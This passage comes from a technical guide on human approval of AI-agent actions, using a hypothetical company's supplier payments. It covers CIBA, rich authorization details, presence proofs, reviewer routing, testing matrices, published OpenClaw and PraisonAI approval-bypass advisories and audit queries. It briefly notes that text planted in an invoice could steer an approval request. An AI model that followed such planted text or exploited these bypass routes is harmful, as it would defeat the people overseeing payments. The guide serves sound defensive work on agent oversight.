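The tool receives a description of the event, but the sample code sends the coordinator only the fixed message "Emergency protocol triggered". The coordinator can't tell whether a lion has escaped or the alarm is false, and the wording suggests that the protocol has already started. Another Auth0 example builds the message from the tool's arguments, asking whether the user wants to buy a given quantity of a product. It leaves out the price limit, and the approver is the signed-in user. For Ana's payment, the developer would combine the two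 approaches, taking the approver from the authority table and the details from the stored call.

Even then, CIBA's message field is poorly suited to a whole approval request. Fernandez and colleagues intended it to help people match two screens, and they recommend short, plain text such as a random code shown on both. This works for a shopper at a till, but Chloe can't see Ana's screen. A CIBA profile from ConnectID (2026) requires the field and uses it for a readable statement of purpose, which is closer to what Chloe needs.

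CIBA requests can also expire quickly. In a sample response in Ping Identity's documentation, the request expires after 120 seconds, so Chloe could miss it by taking a phone call. The company should keep the full request in its own queue for as long as the decision can wait. It can start CIBA after Chloe has read the page and pressed "approve", so the prompt on her phone confirms a decision she has just made.

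### Adding the payment's details to the token

A permission such as `emergency:start` is a fixed label. An equivalent for payments, say `payments:release`, would cover €18 and €18,400 alike. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a field that describes the action itself, and applications can include it in a CIBA request. For Ana's payment it might contain:

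```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "invoice": "5518",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "18400.00" },
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(full number, ending 0417)" }
}
```

The identity provider uses these details to ask Chloe for consent and then issues a token tied to them. It must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. The payment service must still enforce the details when it receives the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general way to compare two sets of details, because the details' meaning depends on the service. The developer must therefore specify whether a token for €18,400 also permits a payment of €18,000, which it shouldn't if the approval is for one exact payment.

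OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) covers the next step, when one program calls another. A program presents a token to the identity provider and receives a different one, often for a single service or with fewer permissions. The new token can identify both the person whose rights it carries and the program acting for that person. After Chloe's approval, the agent could obtain a token that works only at the payment service and identifies the agent as acting for her. The payment log would then contain both names. If the agent used Chloe's own token instead, the log might show the payment as if she had made it herself.

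None of the three standards determines whether Chloe is the right person to ask. Suppose the developer's code names Ben in the CIBA request for €18,400. Ben sees the correct amount and account on his phone and approves. His approval produces a valid token, which the agent exchanges for one that the payment service accepts. Every step follows the standards, even though the payment exceeds Ben's €5,000 limit.

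The server has to consult the authority table before it chooses a recipient, and check that person's authority again when the answer arrives. The model should not influence the recipient's identifier. Otherwise, text planted in an invoice could direct the request to whoever is most likely to approve it.

### When to ask for fresh proof of presence

If Chloe signs in at nine and approves the payment at ten, her session shows only that the click came from a browser where she had signed in. Somebody at her unlocked laptop could have clicked, and so could an agent that operates her browser. Requiring her to prove she is present when she approves guards against both. She might unlock a passkey (a credential stored on her device) with a fingerprint or PIN, or touch a hardware key (a small device that holds such a credential).

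Gervais separates three things that such a proof might establish: that a biometric pattern matches, that a living person took part, and that this person decided to approve. WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, likewise distinguishes testing that a user is present, typically by a touch, from verifying the user by PIN, password or biometric. A touch shows only that somebody touched the key, so a payment approval also needs verification. A face match needs to be paired with a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, because a camera can capture a face during ordinary use of the phone.

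Gervais would ask for fresh confirmation when an action is hard to reverse, moves money or data out of the organisation, or widens the agent's own permissions. By that test, the payment to a new supplier would need confirmation, but a saved draft wouldn't. Confirming adds little time to the review. On the busy day described earlier, Chloe decides on 25 payments and spends an hour and a quarter reviewing them. At ten seconds each, the proofs would add about four minutes.

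The larger problems are that people can start approving requests out of habit, as with any frequent prompt, and that they can lose their keys. If Chloe leaves her key at home, the company shouldn't accept a texted code instead, because a thief would then need only that code. She can register a spare key in advance, or the request can go to another approver.

A plain prompt on a phone is weaker proof. According to Gervais, NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because users may approve without comparing. Attackers exploit this by sending prompts until someone gives in. CIBA's matching code depends on the same comparison. CIBA also has an optional secret code that the user must supply before the provider sends a prompt, but only Chloe should know hers. If Chloe starts the prompt from the request page, she can enter the code herself and knows that any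 prompt she didn't start is suspicious.

### The Yubico and iProov designs

In March 2026, IBM described a design it developed with Auth0 and Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey hardware key. IBM's agents propose actions, and a "consent engine" applies the company's policy. Routine actions proceed, but for high-risk ones, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the decision maker a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X." For the highest-stakes actions, that person must also touch a YubiKey.

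Yubico claims that the touch shows the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents anyone from replaying or remotely manipulating it. IBM claims to provide clear proof that a specific person authorised the action, but its account includes no test results.

IBM's example includes the vendor's name but not the account, which is what changed in Chloe's case. A YubiKey also has no screen, so she would rely on her phone or laptop to display the payment correctly. As Gervais points out, a signature doesn't prove that the application displayed accurate information. IBM calls the recipient the authorised decision maker but doesn't explain how the system finds that person. A company would have to identify them from its own authority table.

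TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion piece by a Yubico product manager, argues that criminals can intercept phone approvals through social engineering or by taking over a phone number. Taking over a number is more of a threat to texted codes than to an app on an enrolled phone. The argument for hardware keys is reasonable for large payments, although Yubico profits from it. Signing each action separately with such a key is new, and Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware backed authorization for AI agent workflows* reports that the feature relies partly on a developer preview of a WebAuthn extension.

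Under the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), software pauses an agent's action, shows a person the exact action, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and verifies that proof before the action runs. HAPS does not require a particular kind of proof. iProov, which sells face verification, published it in September 2026 as an experimental specification with a partial reference implementation, and invited criticism.

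A month later, iProov launched a hosted service based on HAPS. Cerbos, a separate product that applies access policies, determines when an action needs approval. iProov's service shows the action to a named approver, checks their face and issues a signed credential for one use. According to iProov, changing the amount or destination makes the credential invalid, and the result proves that "the right person approved this action". A reliable face check could establish that the approver was Chloe, but whether she was the right person depends on the company's policy. iProov's announcements don't report an independent test of that claim or of the rest of the service.

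In November, Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reported that NIST was still looking for baseline requirements for trust in agents. A company that adopts one of these designs may therefore have to change it later.

Some products send the request to whoever supervises the agent. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes one in which a human supervisor authorises sensitive operations with a passkey. At Ana's company, that supervisor might well be Ana, and her passkey would then be strong evidence that she had approved her own request.

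### Choosing a reviewer

The server can list possible reviewers from the authority table. It removes the requester and anyone whose limit is too low for the call, then anyone who is away. For the €4,200 payment, Ben and Chloe remain. The request should go to Ben, because that leaves Chloe more time for the payments only she can approve.

PromptQL advises sending each request to the owner of the outcome rather than to a generic administrators' address. If the server sends a request to ten people, each may assume that another will deal with it, and all ten will have seen its contents. Sending it to one named reviewer avoids both problems, but the payment stalls if that person is ill. A sensible compromise is to start with one reviewer and add a deputy if there is no answer after a set time. The zoo tutorial names a single coordinator, who may be asleep when a lion escapes, so in an emergency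 a real zoo should alert several people at once and act on the first valid answer.

PromptQL also suggests letting a manager reassign a request. Reassignment should change only who receives it. If Chloe's manager tries to reassign the €18,400 payment to Ben, the server should refuse, just as it would refuse Ben's approval. The next reviewer should also see any earlier rejection and the reason for it. Otherwise Ana, or the agent, could keep resubmitting a payment until someone approved it.

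A deputy needs their own authority. Suppose the company appoints Fatima as a senior payment approver while Chloe is on holiday. Whoever controls the authority table should add an entry for Fatima with a limit, a start date and an end date. If Chloe gave Fatima her password instead, the log would record Fatima's approvals as Chloe's. Chloe could safely forward her notifications to Fatima, but Fatima would still need the entry in the table to approve payments.

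### Deadlines and silence

Cloudflare's approval function can wait for months or longer, so the company using it has to set its own deadline. For the €18,400 payment, it can choose a deadline that leaves enough time to make the four o'clock batch.

| Time | What the server does if nobody has answered |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Sends the request to Chloe |
| 12:00 | Reminds her |
| 13:30 | Sends the request to Fatima as well |
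| 15:00 | Warns Ana that the payment may miss the batch |
| 15:45 | Closes the request without paying |

AWS recommends setting a time limit for review and an escalation path for when the primary reviewers are unavailable. Escalation should bring in more people with enough authority, or people with more authority, but it should never lower the authority the action requires. At 15:30 the payment still needs a senior approver, even if the printer is impatient.

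The server treats a request that closes without an answer as unapproved, because silence doesn't show whether Chloe agreed, missed the notification or never received it. If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could send a false invoice the evening before a public holiday and wait, or bury it among so many requests that nobody reviewed it in time.

PromptQL treats an unanswered request as rejected. That is safe, but a separate "expired" status is more accurate because nobody has judged the payment. Ana then knows to find an available approver instead of looking for a fault in the invoice. An auditor can also count the expired requests to see where the company has too few approvers.

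Waiting can also cause harm, such as a late fee or a supplier stopping deliveries. Where the harm would be serious, someone with authority can decide in advance what the agent should do. For a regular bill, that could be a standing approval. For a stolen company card, where delay helps the thief, the authority table could allow the agent to block the card at once and tell a person afterwards. The log should then name the rule and the person who approved it, and should not record a new approval, because nobody gave one.

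## Testing and auditing the approval check

Anyone auditing an existing approval system needs to know how it responds when people with and without the authority to approve a call press "approve". The hypothetical company has five people and three pending calls, so an auditor can test all 15 combinations. Under the authority table, the system should accept the approval in four of them.

| Reviewer | Pay €4,200 | Pay €18,400 | Change bank details |
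|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dev | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | **Accept** | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chloe | **Accept** | **Accept** | Refuse |
| Eli | Refuse | Refuse | **Accept** |

A system that checks only who owns the conversation wrongly accepts Ana three times and refuses all four valid approvals, so it is wrong in 7 of the 15 cases. Other incomplete checks produce different errors.

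| What the system checks | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly refuses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person owns the conversation | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Whether the person can open the conversation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Whether the person has any approver role | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Whether the person's role covers the tool | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing, because it refuses everyone | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The total number of errors is a poor score on its own. A system that refuses everyone makes fewer errors than the ownership check but is useless, and the single error in the fourth row lets Ben release €18,400. A tester should therefore report wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals separately. The tester should also run all 15 cases, because a random sample of five would miss that single error two times in three.

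Each test case needs a new pending call, because a call runs once its approval is accepted. The tester should use test accounts in a copy of the system, connected to a test version of the payment system. Whoever owns the payment policy should write down the expected result of each case before testing starts. If a developer works out the expected results from the code, the tests will only show that the code behaves as written, not whether it follows the policy.

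### Changing one fact at a time

When one of the 15 cases fails, the tester may not know why, because Ana and Chloe differ in both access and authority. The tester can narrow down the cause by starting from a case that works and changing one fact. Suppose Ana has shared her conversation with Ben, who approves the €4,200 payment.

| Change | Expected result | Effect in the payment system |
|---|---|---|
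| None | Accepted | One payment of €4,200 to the registered account |
| Ben loses access to the conversation but keeps his role | Accepted | One payment of €4,200 to the registered account |
| Ben keeps access but loses his role | Refused | No payment |
| The amount is €5,000.00 | Accepted | One payment of €5,000.00 |
| The amount is €5,000.01 | Refused | No payment |
| The supplier already has €1,000 approved that day | Refused | Only the earlier €1,000 |
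| Ben requested the payment himself | Refused | No payment |
| The authority table is empty | Refused | No payment |

After each refusal, the call should also still be pending, so that someone else can decide on it.

The fault in the last row occurred in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35594 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reports that the software could treat an empty list of approvers as explicit permission to approve. Version 2026.4.12 fixed this in April and added tests with unauthorised senders.

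The tester should check the payment system itself, since a message such as "refused" shows only what the approval software reported. The company pays in a batch at four o'clock, so the tester has to run the batch before concluding that no payment went out.

Testers can also mistake a missing payment for a refusal when the test payment system was offline. Every refusal therefore needs a matching case that differs by one fact, is accepted and produces a payment. Deng and colleagues ran paired tests of n8n workflows and excluded two that failed this control for approvals.

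### Testing every route

The tester should repeat these cases for each way a decision can arrive, such as the approval page, the API, the chat client and the buttons in notifications. In March 2026, OpenClaw's typed approval command in Discord lacked a check against the list of approvers. In its channel for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, the approval buttons skipped the check that typed commands went through, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mgq6-vr84-7m2j* (2026). NIST's *CVE-2026-35630* (2026) lists versions before 2026.5.18 as affected.

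A fix that comes with a test may still cover only one route. When OpenClaw's developers fixed the chat command in February, GitHub's advisory listed a test file alongside the changed source file. Six weeks later, OSV published the Discord fault, which involved the same source file.

Testers can easily overlook routes that don't look like approvals. For example, a person might be able to continue a paused run without recording a decision. According to the documentation for the agent framework Agno, continuing a run that still needs an approval requires the same permission as deciding on it. This check applies only when the developer has enabled authorisation, so the tester has to use the live system's settings. Agno's *Control in-flight agent runs with approval status tracking and admin enforcement* describes the check on continuing as an addition that closes gaps between pausing and resuming.

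A product may also have a whole server that nobody tested. Network-AI, a library for coordinating agents, shipped with a web-accessible approval inbox that had no authentication. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mxjx-28vx-xjjj* (2026), the maintainer had already fixed the same class of fault twice on another server in the product. Version 5.12.2 fixed the inbox. A tester should list the routes from the running system, because the documentation may omit some.

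Chat channels need two further tests. The first uses two pending calls. After Ben approves one, the other must still be pending. PraisonAI, another agent framework, would have failed this test because its Discord approvals did not tie an answer to a particular request. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8579-rgg5-ph2m* (2026), it also had no list of approvers, so anyone who could post in the channel could approve. The project fixed the fault in version 4.6.59.

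In the second test, Ana changes her display name to "Chloe" and tries to approve. The system should still refuse her. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traced many faults in OpenClaw's chat channels to a single cause. The software identified senders by details that can change on the messaging platform. The check should use the platform's permanent account identifier, linked to the company's staff record.

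Reading the code can narrow the search. The vulnerability database GCVE reproduces the entry on missing authorisation from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. According to the entry, the fault may arise when developers adapt a single-user application for several users. Many company agents begin this way. The entry recommends automated analysis to find common patterns of authorisation code. Such a tool might find a route with no check, but it can't determine that Ben's limit should be €5,000.

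### How common the fault is

Nobody seems to have measured how many deployed agents fail to check the reviewer's authority, but published advisories report this fault in released software, including NanoClaw and the three products in this table.

| Product | Advisory published in 2026 | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | February | The approvals permission, on the chat route |
| OpenClaw | March | The approver list, for typed commands in Discord |
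| OpenClaw | April | A refusal when the approver list is empty |
| OpenClaw | May | The approver's identity, for buttons in QQ |
| PraisonAI | June | The approver's identity and the link to one request |
| Network-AI | June | Any proof of who is calling the approval inbox |
| OpenClaw | July | The right kind of approver, for plugin actions in Slack |
| OpenClaw | July | The approvals or administrator permission, on some chat requests |

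GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) describes a flaw that could make OpenClaw treat a request from a client with limited permissions as if it came from an outside messaging channel. OpenClaw would then skip the permission check for direct clients.

Outside researchers found at least three of the OpenClaw faults. GitHub's February advisory credits one, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* credits another for reporting the Discord fault, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18* credits a third for reporting the QQ button fault. OpenClaw's long list of faults may partly reflect how many people examined it. Its code is public, and the project had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch. A company's internal agent gets no such attention and usually no public advisory, so a lack of reported faults is weak evidence that it has none.

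Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, sorting them by where the fault lay. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway that connects the program's parts and 119 concerned the chat channels. Neither figure shows how many involved a reviewer without approval authority.

Deng and colleagues saw n8n workflows run actions that had been rejected. This is a different fault, because it concerns whether the answer to an approval request controls the action, not who may give that answer.

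These studies suggest that a tester who finds one missing check should expect to find others if the system checks trust separately at each layer and each point in the code, without a common boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues describe this design as OpenClaw's main weakness. Each of its 15 chat adapters implemented its own authorisation. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenClaw's security problems cluster around recurring boundary failures.

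A better estimate would require a sample of agents that several people use, permission from the agents' owners, and a table for each agent like the one for Ana's company.

### What the audit log has to hold

Testing shows how the system behaves now, but auditors need the log to see what people have done with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human principal. A payment has at least two, the requester and the reviewer, so a log with a single "user" field can't record both.

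| Question | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Requester, conversation identifier, time | Ana, conversation 118, 09:52 |
| Who decided? | Reviewer from the signed-in session, route, times of notification, opening and answer, decision, any escalation | Chloe, on the approval page, notified 10:00, opened 10:04, approved 10:07 |
| By what authority? | Role, limit, version of the authority table, supplier's total | Senior payment approver, €50,000, version 12, total €18,400 |
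| What ran? | Execution identity, tool, final arguments, digest, result from the target system | Service account, €18,400 to the account ending 0417, the bank's reference |

The second row largely follows AWS's recommendation to record the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The third row is an addition to that list. Without it, an auditor can see that Chloe approved the payment but has to work out whether she was allowed to.

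Workflow software may not record who reviewed a request. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the reviewer answers in an approval application, which passes the answer to the workflow service using its own credentials rather than the reviewer's. AWS therefore advises adding logs from the approval application that record the reviewer's identity and reasons.

For the last row, UT Austin recommends recording the predicted and observed effects separately, along with the identifiers the outside system assigned. An auditor can then compare the €18,400 Chloe approved with the amount the bank reported.

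The log should also include refusals. If Dev tries to approve payments every Friday and the system always refuses him, the payment records will show nothing unusual. The log should refer to the conversation by its identifier and omit its text, or every auditor will be able to read about the colleague's expense claim.

### Queries that reveal trouble

The queries below assume a table of decisions with the fields above. The first finds approvals by the requester:

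```
select action_id, reviewer, decided_at
from decisions
where decision = 'approved'
  and reviewer = requester;
```

The second finds approvals by people who had no matching entry in the authority table:

```
select d.action_id, d.reviewer, d.decided_at
from decisions d
where d.decision = 'approved'
  and not exists (
    select 1 from authority_history a
    where a.person = d.reviewer
      and a.action_type = d.action_type
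      and (a.max_total is null or d.supplier_total <= a.max_total)
      and d.decided_at >= a.valid_from
      and d.decided_at <  a.valid_to);
```

Here `supplier_total` includes the call under review, and current entries have an end date far in the future. The query has to use the authority table as it stood on the day of the decision. With today's table, it would flag every payment Fatima properly approved while Chloe was on holiday. Joint approvals above €50,000 will also appear in the results and need a separate query that checks for two different approvers, at least one of them senior.

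The third finds approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the request:

```
select reviewer, count(*)
from decisions
where decision = 'approved'
  and decided_at - opened_at < interval '10 seconds'
group by reviewer;
```

A suitable threshold depends on the request. At about four words a second, a 120-word request takes 30 seconds to read, so a ten-second threshold leaves a wide margin. One fast approval proves little, since Chloe may have discussed the invoice with Ana beforehand. But if most of Ben's approvals take three seconds, he probably isn't reading the requests. A slow approval doesn't show that he read the request, because he may have left the page open during lunch.

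The company can test reviewers' attention more directly by adding a few requests with deliberate errors, marked on the server so that they can't run even if someone approves them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to rank Ben against Chloe. The company should tell reviewers that it runs these tests.

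All of these checks start from recorded decisions, so they can't find a payment that went out without one. To find such payments, the auditor has to start from the bank's records and look for payments from the agent's service account that have no matching approval. Even one means there is a way around the approval check. The reverse comparison finds approved payments that never went out.

### From symptom to repair

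| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters appear as reviewers of their own payments | The system checks ownership of the conversation | Check the authority table and exclude the requester |
| Chloe can't open a request addressed to her | The request uses the conversation's access rule | Give each pending action its own page and access rule |
| Ben can approve €18,400 | The check compares only his role and the tool | Compare the stored amount and the supplier's total with his limit |
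| The website refuses Dev but the chat client accepts him | One route uses the program's identity or has no check | Check in the function that applies decisions, and pass it the reviewer's identity |
| Anyone can approve calls to a new tool | The software treats a missing entry as permission | Refuse any call without an entry |
| Answering one request releases another | The answer carries no link to an exact action | Require the action's identifier and digest |
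| Every decision in the log has the same reviewer | The log records the approval application's account | Record the signed-in person before passing on the answer |
| A rejected payment goes out | The workflow continues whatever the answer is | Run the payment only on the approved branch, and test a rejection |
| The bank shows a payment without an approval | Another tool or program can use the same account | Remove that access, or have the payment service require a valid decision |

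After a repair, the tester should rerun the failed case and then try it on every other route. A report in GitLab's database about one OpenClaw chat command describes an earlier advisory as having the "same authorization class, but different command path". Searching for similar commands after the first report might have found both.

### Adding the check to a live system

If a company enforces a new check immediately, it may block legitimate payments, because its authority table is probably out of date. Starting with a logging period is safer. During this period, the old rule stays in force while the new check only records what it would have refused. A full month is a sensible minimum because it includes the month-end payments.

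Suppose the old system lets anyone who can open a conversation give approval, and the new check would have refused 120 of the 2,000 approvals given in one month.

| Reason for the refusal | Approvals | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Fatima approved as Chloe's deputy but has no entry | 70 | Adds an entry with dates and a limit, if finance confirms the arrangement |
| Ana approved her own requests | 35 | Leaves the table alone and tells Ana who has to approve |
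| Ben exceeded his limit | 12 | Asks the owner of the payment policy whether the limit is still right |
| The server couldn't read the amount | 3 | Repairs the parser |

Someone from finance has to judge each group, and some refusals should remain. Adding everyone in the log to the table until the refusals disappear would give Ana permanent authority over her own payments because she has been using authority she never had.

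The logging period also misses rightful approvals that the old rule blocks. If the old system never lets Chloe reach the approve button, she doesn't appear in the log. The company therefore also needs to run the 15 cases against the new check in a test copy.

While the check only logs, the old fault stays open. A month's delay may be acceptable for small payments to known suppliers, but the company should immediately close an approval server that anyone can reach without signing in. Changes to suppliers' bank details are a good place to start enforcing the check, because a wrongful approval could redirect every later payment to that supplier. There were only five such changes on the busy day described earlier, so finance can sort out a mistaken refusal by telephone.

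Payments can follow once the only remaining refusals are ones that finance expects. The reviewer should see why each refusal happened and who can approve instead. Payments approved under the old rule but not yet sent should return for a new decision. If the new check fails badly, Chloe can release urgent payments in the payment system herself while the developers repair it, since switching back to the old rule would let Ana approve payments again.

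The 15 cases and the one-change tests should then run automatically before every release and whenever a framework update or a new messaging channel changes how decisions arrive. They should also run when the authority table changes, with new expected answers from finance. For example, if Ben's limit rises to €20,000, the correct answer to his approval of the €18,400 payment changes from refuse to accept.
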